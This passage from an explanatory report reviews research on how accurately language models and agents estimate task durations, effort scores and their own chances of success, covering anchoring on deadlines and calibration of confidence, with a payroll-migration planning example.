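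The role of human durations is less certain. In a preliminary study, an earlier Fable model estimated about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times, so neither simply repeated human durations. They may have started from a human duration and shortened it too little, which would resemble anchoring, but neither paper tested this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents might also learn typical durations from the timestamps on tool use in their training data, or make wrong assumptions about how fast they generate text. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

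### How long people's work takes

Most of the payroll plan concerns people's time, and errors in estimating it go in both directions. The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates against the recorded time that developers spent on 1,000 tasks in open-source software projects. The developers had also estimated how long the tasks would take. They knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took, while Claude received only each task's title and description.

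Claude was almost as good as the developers at ranking the tasks by length, with a rank correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50. Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers'. The gap is wider on a measure that also reflects how much longer one task takes than another. The correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual time was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these correlations shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and the developers' for about 45%.

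Claude overestimated the time short tasks would take and underestimated the time for long ones. Overall, it was more prone to overestimate than the developers were. Kahneman and Tversky's formula also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so even an ideal forecaster would overestimate the tasks that turn out short and underestimate those that turn out long. The pattern therefore does not by itself show poor judgment. Planners still have to allow for Claude's optimism about long tasks, because a few long tasks often determine when a project ends.

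In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in two other models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They gave each model a full task description and example tasks with known durations, then asked how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human reviewers had sorted into four classes from "under 15 minutes" to "over 4 hours", the estimates bunched together and separated the longer classes poorly. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated their durations.

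The Cybench comparison exaggerates how pessimistic the estimates are. The recorded time for each challenge is how long the first human team took to solve it in a competition. A typical expert would need longer than the fastest team, so even an accurate estimate of expert time would look too long.

Liu and colleagues did better by estimating time from task difficulty instead of asking a model for it. They recorded which of many models solved each task, calculated its difficulty from these results, and converted difficulty into human time using tasks that people had already completed. On Cybench, 92.3% of the resulting estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The method is of little use to the manager, who cannot have dozens of models attempt her payroll migration before she plans it. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports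 a log correlation of 0.74 for a carefully tuned AI system that estimates how many hours of engineering work a coding agent's session is equivalent to. Cognition sells that agent, and the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a specialized estimator could outperform a general chatbot.

Experts can also be optimistic when they estimate other people's work. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take people 12.5 hours on average. The analysts who did them needed more than 18 hours, roughly 44% longer. The estimate assumed an efficient worker with familiar routines, but the analysts also had to follow detailed outside requirements. Only one professional made the estimate, but a manager could easily leave out the same kind of extra work.

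### Relative effort scores

Many software teams rate tasks in story points, which are scores for relative effort, instead of hours. In one project, a request for a new way to arrange a planning board received 13 points, while fixing a link that failed to select the right item received 3. The scores have no fixed unit, so a 5 in one team can mean more work than a 5 in another.

Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, asked four models to predict the story points, or effort scores, that teams had assigned in 16 software projects. Without any examples from the project, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.24 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Earlier systems that learned from 80% of a project's scores reached 0.32 to 0.33. DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 beat those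 systems, while Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano did not.

Five examples from the same project raised all four models' averages, with DeepSeek's reaching 0.45. Examples helped less in Anthropic's test. With ten tasks and their actual durations as examples, Claude's log correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.48, but its rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39. A few past tasks may help a model match a team's scale without helping it much to judge which tasks are harder.

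Shetty and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy in comparing tasks depends on how it is asked. When asked which of two tasks had the higher score, models were right between 56% and 63% of the time on average, depending on the model. When they scored each task separately and the researchers compared the numbers, they were right between 59% and 74% of the time. People, by contrast, generally find direct comparison easier. A manager who wants to know which of her tasks are largest would probably get a more accurate answer by asking the model about each one separately.

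None of this shows whether the models are optimistic, because they were predicting the team's own score, not the time the work took. If a team habitually underestimates a certain kind of task, a model that predicts its scores perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

### A schedule with both kinds of work

Suppose a chatbot plans a move to a new payroll system. The plan allows 39 hours for an agent to write and test scripts that convert the old records, and 60 hours for staff to check records and compare the old system's payslips with the new one's. If the forecast for the agent is three times too long, as Sol's were on average, the agent needs only 13 hours. Suppose also that the staff need 86 hours, an overrun close to that of the analysts in *FrontierFinance*.

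The plan overestimates the agent's work by 26 hours and underestimates the staff's work by the same amount, so the planned total of 99 hours matches the hours actually worked. Whether the project finishes on time depends on how the agent's and the staff's work are scheduled around each other.

| Arrangement | Planned finish | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks start together | Hour 60 | Hour 86 |
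| Staff start as soon as the agent finishes | Hour 99 | Hour 99 |
| Staff start at hour 39, as scheduled | Hour 99 | Hour 125 |

The agent's early finish helps only if the staff are waiting for its results and are free to start at hour 13. If both blocks start together, the staff's work alone determines the finish date. If the staff have other duties until hour 39, the converted records go unused for 26 hours. In both cases the project finishes 26 hours late, although the plan estimated the total work correctly.

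The size of these errors is only illustrative, because the agents in the AgentTime forecasts typically worked for minutes, not days, and their errors may differ on longer jobs. A chatbot could also err in either direction on the staff's work, since Claude underestimated long software tasks but overestimated more often overall. If the chatbot's 39 hours describe a person writing the conversion scripts, they are not a forecast of the agent's time, and dividing them by three would be the wrong correction. The manager should therefore state who will do each task when she asks for an estimate, and compare the agent's and the staff's estimates with separate records of past work.

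## How a number in the question pulls a model's estimate

Experiments with software professionals show how far a number like the manager's six months can move an estimate, and researchers have since repeated some of these experiments with language models.

### Estimates by software professionals

In a 2005 experiment by Aranda and Easterbrook, the documents for a software project contained an implausible guess at how long the work would take. Çalıklı and Alhamed report that people who read a guess of 2 months estimated 5.1 months on average, while people who read 20 months estimated 15.4. The anchoring index measures the strength of this pull:

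anchoring index = difference between the estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

The index here is 10.3 ÷ 18, or 0.57. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. If 0.57 held for the payroll project, writing "four months" instead of "six months" would shorten the model's estimate by a little over a month.

A number in the question can pull an estimate even if nobody offers it as a guess. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation* (2010), Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 employees of a web-development company the same description of a system for ordering office dinners, divided into eight features. Some estimated how many hours the whole system would take. Others first estimated how many features the company could deliver in a week of about 30 working hours, and then how many hours the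 rest would need. The totals should have been about the same, but the median was 220 hours among those who estimated the whole system at once and 85 among those who started with a week.

The employees who first estimated one week's work allowed about 10 hours per feature for that week and 13 for the remaining features. Those who estimated the whole system at once allowed 28 hours per feature. People seem to have made a hopeful guess about one week and then extended it to the rest of the project.

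Participants made these estimates in five to ten minutes, and the effect was less certain in a repeat with other professionals. The medians there were 200 and 120 hours, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.19). Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik also don't know how long the system would have taken. They argue that 85 hours was too low because 46 outsourcing companies, paid to prepare ordinary estimates for almost the same system, had a median of 190 hours. Software projects also use, on average, 30–40% more effort than estimated.

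### The same experiment with language models

Çalıklı and Alhamed asked GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both kinds of question. They prepared 880 prompts, each listing eight features from one of three open-source software projects. In the main experiment, the model played a project manager whose developers would do the work. In some prompts, they asked for the total effort. In others, they asked what the developers could finish in the first 30, 60 or 120 working hours, and then how much effort the rest would take.

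The table shows the median estimates in hours, with anchoring indices calculated from those medians.

| Model | No period named | 30 hours | 60 hours | 120 hours | Index, 30 to 60 | Index, 60 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 | 150 | 220 | 360 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 | 150 | 195 | 360 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 135 | 180 | 300 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Three of the indices differ from the published ones. Çalıklı and Alhamed give 3.50 and 2.17 for GPT-4 and 4.00 for Llama's second step, but these values do not follow from their medians.

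Naming a period of 30 hours in the question cut GPT-4's median estimate by a factor of 27, compared with 2.6 for the people in the original experiment. It also made the answers nearly uniform, with GPT-4 giving exactly 150 hours for at least half of the 88 different sets of features. The estimates evidently depended more on the period in the question than on the work.

The experiment has no record of the hours actually worked, so it can't show whether the lower estimates are too low. A preliminary test with the original dinner system suggests that the high estimates may be worse. GPT-4's median estimate for that system was 2,000 hours when the question named no period and 120 when it named a week. If the system really took about 310 hours, which is 40% more than the professionals' 220, then 120 would be less than half the true figure and 2,000 would be more than six times the true figure.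 In that case, naming the week would have made GPT-4's estimate more accurate, although too optimistic.

The model's assigned role also affected its estimates. When the prompt gave no period, GPT-4's median estimate fell from 4,000 hours as a manager to 800 as a developer who would do all the work itself. Llama's fell from 2,850 to 1,200 and Gemini's from 1,000 to 300. This resembles the planning fallacy, but 800 hours could be closer to the truth than 4,000. GPT-4's estimates as a manager might also have been for a larger team, but the experiment did not test this. A planner who writes "I will do this myself" could get a much shorter estimate than one who writes "my team will do this".

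### Interpreting an index above 1

Çalıklı and Alhamed interpret an index above 1 as extremely strong anchoring. But the usual explanation of anchoring cannot produce one. It holds that people start from the anchor and adjust part of the way towards the figure they would otherwise have given:

estimate = anchor + a × (unanchored estimate − anchor)

Because a is between 0 and 1, raising the anchor by one hour raises the estimate by 1 − a hours, which is at most one hour. GPT-4's estimates rose by 2.33 hours for each extra hour in the question, so something else must have contributed.

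The model may estimate that a similar share of the work gets done whatever period the question gives. If it estimates that the developers can finish one fifth of the features in 30 hours, and the rest goes at the same pace, the total is 150 hours. If the estimate is still one fifth when the period is 60 hours, the total becomes 300. Each extra hour in the question then adds five hours to the estimated total, even though the model has not adjusted from an anchor.

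GPT-4's medians fit a weaker version of this explanation. At a constant pace, they imply that the developers would finish 20% of the work in 30 hours, 27% in 60 and 33% in 120. If the estimates had been consistent with the first, the shares would have been 20%, 40% and 80%, and the total would have stayed at 150 hours. These shares are calculated from the totals, not from the features that GPT-4 listed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

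People's estimates can behave the same way. In another of Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's experiments, students estimated how long it would take to copy 24 pages by hand. Those who first considered how many pages they could copy in half an hour gave a median of 270 minutes, and those who first considered two hours gave 420. The index is 150 ÷ 90, or 1.67.

Ratios give a fairer comparison between people and models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses this version of the index:

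proportional index = log(high estimate ÷ low estimate) ÷ log(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 again means no effect, but 1 now means the estimate grows in proportion to the anchor. With anchors of 30 and 120 hours, the proportional index is 0.63 for GPT-4 and Llama and 0.58 for Gemini. For people, it is 0.48 in the experiment with guesses of 2 and 20 months, and 0.32 in the copying task. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but on this measure the models were only moderately more susceptible than people.

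### Anchoring in newer models

GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, and studies of newer models mostly use factual questions instead of project estimates. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some prompts first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. Others mentioned an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine had stopped on. A question counted as anchored if the number shifted the model's answers by a large and statistically significant amount.

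The share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5% for the smallest model to 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o was anchored on 27.3%. For the higher-or-lower questions, the average index was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people. Huang and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, so an answer that moved away from the anchor also raised the index. Irrelevant numbers had less effect, anchoring Qwen3-235B on only 5% of questions.

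Jhang's November 2026 results include current models. The prompts contained figures 1.5 times too high or too low, described as the output of a random-number generator. On average, these figures had little effect on estimates from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

These results are reassuring about random numbers, but they are weaker evidence about deadlines. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring test for GPT-6.1 Sol because the model could already answer so many of the questions, but no model can have memorized how long the manager's payroll project will take. A deadline also looks like evidence of how long the work will take. In a separate experiment, Jhang asked models which of two everyday choices would be better for someone. Their answers usually changed little when they were told that one choice was a randomly assigned default, but changed a lot when they were told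 that an informed adviser had recommended one. A model that is unaffected by a random number could therefore still respond strongly to a date in a project plan.

### Certainty and the path through the model

A model's certainty seems to affect how easily a number moves its answer. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite an earlier study by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when they were not, whether or not their answers were accurate. If this carries over to forecasts, an estimate for an unfamiliar project is especially exposed to anchoring, because the model has little reason to be confident in any particular figure.

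Huang and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where the anchor takes effect. They traced ten anchored questions through Llama-3.1-8B, which processes a prompt through a series of 32 layers. They disrupted the model's processing, then restored its original internal activity at one layer and one word at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. The words of the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle. They concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, which other information could dilute later on.

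Owusu and colleagues found that the layers most involved in anchoring differ between models. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and compared prompts that mentioned a slot-machine number, the anchor, with prompts that replaced it with a string of X's. They then ranked the connections between parts of each model by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen models of similar size.

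Within each model, about two thirds of the highest-ranked connections were the same for high and low anchors. Weakening these shared connections might therefore reduce errors from both high and low anchors. But connections that explained the effect before post-training sometimes explained much less of it afterwards, so a developer would have to check that the fix still worked after each round of training. Both studies examined small models, and neither tested estimates of time or effort.

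Asking for a range instead of a single figure may not prevent anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, calculated the probability that six small, older models gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. A higher anchor usually raised the average of this distribution, by amounts that varied widely between models. If a prompt contains an anchor, the range could therefore shift along with the best guess and exclude the true duration, while still appearing cautious.

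### Reasoning, warnings and several estimates

Teaching people about anchoring reduces its effect on them but doesn't remove it. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports that anchors shifted developers' estimates by 1.19 standard deviations, but by 0.72 among those who had attended a workshop on biases in judgment. The workshop mainly reduced the effect of high anchors, but low anchors are a bigger risk for planners because an ambitious deadline is one.

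Simple instructions have done even less for models. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with these shares of anchored questions:

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
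| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last remedy, which makes the model reason in two stages, helped noticeably, and only for Llama. Jhang also cites a study by Lou and Sun (2026) in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

Training a model to reason may reduce anchoring more than asking it to reason. Reasoning models had the two lowest scores in Huang and colleagues' test, and Jhang reports that *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in such models during simulated price negotiations. However, DeepSeek-R1's 25% was close to the 27.3% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and the models differ in many other respects. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also tended to mention the anchor less often on questions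 where the anchor had little effect. If a chatbot's reasoning about the payroll project keeps mentioning the six-month deadline, the manager has some reason to distrust the estimate.

Asking a model for several estimates might lead it to consider values further from the anchor, but results have been mixed. Jhang asked for five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average. The high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones. When the small model Qwen3-8B gave a single answer, its estimates after a high anchor were about 2.2 times those after a low anchor, and asking for five estimates reduced this to about 1.3 times. But for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates grew from about 3% to 17%. Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear change. The model writes the five estimates one after another with the same anchor in the prompt, so they are not independent.

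Asking a model for several estimates can also make it less accurate. In a small test with four probability problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 10.9 percentage points when it gave one answer to 19.3 when it gave five. When it gave a single answer first and then five in ascending order, the error was 7.3 points. A planner who wants several estimates could ask for them in that order, but the test was too small to show that this works for project durations.

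Çalıklı and Alhamed propose using the anchor deliberately, by telling the model how many hours similar features actually took. The anchor would then be evidence about the work, as in reference class forecasting. They did not test this, and in Anthropic's study, giving Claude ten past tasks with known durations barely improved its estimates. Real durations should still be a better anchor than a date someone chose for other reasons.

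### How a deadline comes back as an estimate

Suppose a chatbot would estimate nine months for the payroll migration if the question contained no number, and that its anchoring index is 0.5. The manager's six months would then pull its answer halfway towards her own:

9 + 0.5 × (6 − 9) = 7.5 months

She may treat this as an independent opinion that roughly supports her plan, although her own figure has halved the disagreement. If she then averages the two estimates, she gets 6.75 months instead of the 7.5 she would have got using the unanchored estimate, because her number counts both as her own estimate and as an influence on the chatbot's.

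The same thing can happen even if the manager isn't optimistic. If a director has already cut the deadline to four months for budget reasons, the chatbot's answer falls to 6.5 months, although the work is the same. The figure might also be in an attached contract or budget that she has forgotten about. Çalıklı and Alhamed list a client's budget and the effort spent on an old system among the irrelevant details that have shifted software professionals' estimates.

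In this example the chatbot still makes the manager less optimistic. With an index between 0 and 1, its answer lies between her figure and the one it would have given on its own, so anchoring weakens the correction but doesn't reverse it. Asking how much her staff can finish in the first month is riskier, because a hopeful answer about that month could make the estimate for the whole project more optimistic, as in the dinner-system experiment. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik advise project managers and clients to avoid this kind of question, although it is common in teams that plan their work a week or two at a time.

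Repeating the question or asking another chatbot will not reliably expose the problem. When the question named no period, the three models in Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiment gave medians between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, and the disagreement was a clear warning. When it named a period of 30 hours, the medians agreed closely, at 135, 150 and 150, because all three models had received the same number.

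A deadline can be evidence of how long the work will take. If a supplier that has completed 50 payroll migrations proposes six months, a good estimator should move towards that figure. If six months is the time left in the financial year, the manager may need the system by then, but that isn't evidence that her staff can finish it. A chatbot may not be able to tell which kind of deadline it has received unless she explains where the figure came from.

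The manager can measure the pull by asking the same question in new chats and changing only the deadline. If the chatbot estimates six months for a four-month deadline and ten months for a twelve-month deadline, the index is (10 − 6) ÷ (12 − 4), or 0.5. She should repeat each version several times, because a model's answers also vary by chance. The test isolates the effect of the number only if the wording is neutral, because a prompt that defends the deadline could also lead the model to agree with her opinion. A low index would show that the estimate depends little on the deadline she supplied, but the estimate could still be wrong.

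## Whether models know how likely they are to be right

A chatbot's estimate can be wrong even when no number in the question has biased it, so a planner may ask how sure the model is. If the answer were reliable, she could check only the parts of her plan where the model's confidence was low. Researchers have tested such answers on exam questions, numerical estimates and agents' predictions of whether they will complete a task. Models are overconfident in most of these tests, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on how hard the task is and how the researchers ask.

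### Ways of asking for confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it for a probability. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models such as GPT-4 typically stated more than 80% confidence in their answers to exam questions, whether they were right or wrong. The probability that each model assigned internally to its chosen answer was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary chatbot users do not see that number, and it becomes less useful when a model reasons in writing before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once the reasoning has named option C, the model is very likely to write C next even if C is wrong.

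A model's confidence also depends on whether it has already answered. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence in a separate step, without an answer, which reduced overconfidence on hard questions. Models may be biased toward their own answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

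A planner can also ask for a range, either by setting the confidence ("give me a range you are 90% sure of") or by setting the width ("how likely is it that you are within a month?"). A model can be bad at choosing a width even if it is good at judging a probability, because these are different tasks.

### Good ranking with inflated probabilities

Confidence can show which tasks are more likely to succeed than others, and it can also show how likely each one is to succeed. The table uses invented numbers for an agent that stated its chance of success on 100 tasks before trying them.

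| Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 40 points |
| 75% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 35 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |
| All tasks (average 72%) | 100 | 38 | 38% | 34 points |

The agent puts the three groups in the right order but overstates the chance of success in all of them. Researchers usually measure ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and this agent scores 0.70.

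The model's Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by answering 38% every time. Replacing its estimates of 60%, 75% and 90% with 20%, 40% and 70% would improve the Brier score to 0.20. The ranking score would stay at 0.70 because the order of the tasks would not change.

Suppose the manager gives the agent every task with at least an even chance of success. If she relied on the stated figures, she would hand over all 100 tasks, and 62 would fail. She would hand over only the 20 tasks in the top group if she used the actual rates, and 6 of those would fail.

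### Agents' predictions before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it read the record so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, with either a standard prompt or one that told it to look for bugs first.

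| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

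Some of these averages are the sum of the published overconfidence and the actual success rate. The paper's most striking comparison, 77% predicted against 22% achieved, is for Gemini only, after a standard review. The other two models had smaller but still large gaps. All the published Brier scores for estimates made before or after the work were 0.26 or higher, so an agent that answered 50% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

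Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates. After a standard review, the ranking scores were lower than before the work, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. These differences could be chance in a sample of 100 tasks, but all three scores fell. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent was asked to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, and the agent correctly identified the main risk, an internal name it could not look up. After the reviewer saw a tidy piece of code, the estimate rose to 82%, but the code failed.

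The estimates fell during the work by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so the decline is not good evidence of growing realism. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had dropped below its actual success rate. A manager who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would therefore stop good attempts along with bad ones.

### The bug-finding prompt

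Estimates from a reviewer told to look for bugs were the best calibrated of those made before or after the work. In one task, an agent had added a missing identifier to a library catalog's search results. The standard reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would still drop the identifier and gave it 25%, and the change failed.

However, a prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration whenever most attempts fail, even if it doesn't help identify which ones will fail. The bug-finding prompt seems to have done only this for GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for successful attempts and 12 for failed ones, with no improvement in its ranking score. Statistically adjusting GPT's standard estimates to match the results reduced its average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The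 prompt seems to have helped Gemini and Claude more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, although these differences could be due to chance.

If the manager's agent usually succeeds, the same prompt could make its estimates too pessimistic. The faults the agent finds may be more useful to her than the new probability, since she or her staff can check whether they are real.

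The bug-finding prompt also made the three models agree less. Their agreement was poor evidence of success with or without it. Before the work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### Whether to accept the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked a wider range of models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at ranking the tasks than several Llama and GPT models.

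Barkan and colleagues then tested whether failure would teach the models to be more careful. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model could see its earlier results and decline any contract. If its chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

If a model estimates its chance of success at 70%, that implies an average profit of 40 cents per contract. But the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do only half of them, which meant that accepting every contract earned nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

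GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. It earned more because it declined more of the contracts it already rated as less likely to succeed. Its stated chances of success fell only a little, and it did not get better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the chances they stated, so their losses came mainly from inflated estimates.

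The researchers switched off reasoning in these two experiments because a model that could think before replying might have solved the task before predicting its success. In a third experiment, agents worked through 499 longer software tasks and updated their estimates after each step. Some of the agents were reasoning models, but they were no better calibrated than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, unlike the Claude model that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion.

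### Comparisons with people

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five kinds of task. Two of these were guessing what hand-drawn sketches showed and answering trivia questions. In both, participants predicted their scores before the main round and estimated them again afterwards, without being told the results.

| Task and participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
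|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches:** people | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions:** people | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

In the sketch game, people and chatbots were all overconfident beforehand, and only people's estimates improved afterwards. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 but then estimated that it had recognized more than 14. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel presents the finding that only people improved as the general result, but it does not hold for the trivia questions, where people went from nearly right to too pessimistic and both Claude models' estimates became more accurate.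 Even in the sketch game, people's average estimate fell by only 0.2 sketches, although their typical individual error fell from 3.0 to 2.4.

Across all five tasks, the chatbots judged their overall scores more accurately than people judged theirs in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and less accurately in seven. These results give no general reason to trust people's confidence over a chatbot's. But they come from old models and games that last minutes, so they are weak evidence about whether people or chatbots would judge a six-month project better.

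Difficulty explains some of the variation between tasks. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people. This happens because accuracy drops more than confidence as questions get harder. Xu and colleagues report that models' confidence changes even less with difficulty than people's does.

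To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from official life tables. The models were overconfident about being within one year (34.2% confident, when the true chance was 9.6%) but underconfident about being within 20 years (80.5%, when it was 92.0%). The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study succeeded on at most about a third of their tasks, so part of their overconfidence probably reflects how hard the tasks were. The same agents might be much less overconfident, or even underconfident, on routine payroll scripts.

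The reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy far more closely on this test. The five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. The six other models were 66.5% confident, and their guesses had a 52.8% chance of being right. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, and there is no similar table for payroll migrations.

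### Ranges for quantities and costs

Models do worse when they set the width of a range themselves. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. More reasoning widened the ranges but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts of real-world quantities and found that more reasoning generally helped, though only slightly for GPT-5.1. The ranges were still too narrow at every confidence level.

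Asking for higher confidence does not solve the problem. The models in *QuantSightBench* widened their ranges when asked for higher confidence, but not enough, so the share of ranges containing the answer fell further below the requested level. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which used rough estimation questions, that share often stopped rising as the requested confidence increased. Similarly, the students described earlier gave 50% and 99% ranges that were almost equally wide. Naming a confidence level still helps, because the ranges in *QuantSightBench* were narrower and less well calibrated without one.

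In the test closest to project budgeting, agents predicted the cost of their own work. Developers typically charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent's token use can vary up to thirtyfold between attempts at the same task. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) had agents inspect a task and give a range meant to contain the number of tokens they would use 90% of the time. Only 52.7% of the ranges contained the actual number. A statistical model trained on past runs reached 82.0%, still short of 90%. Its best guesses before the work started were no more accurate on average than those of the strongest competing method, so its advantage at that stage was mainly in estimating uncertainty.

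In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), every model also tended to underestimate the number of tokens it would need for a programming task. By contrast, the agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested mostly overestimated their own running time. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a manager should not assume that an agent that overestimates its running time also overestimates its cost. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for single figures, so their study does not test whether agents can give good ranges for durations.

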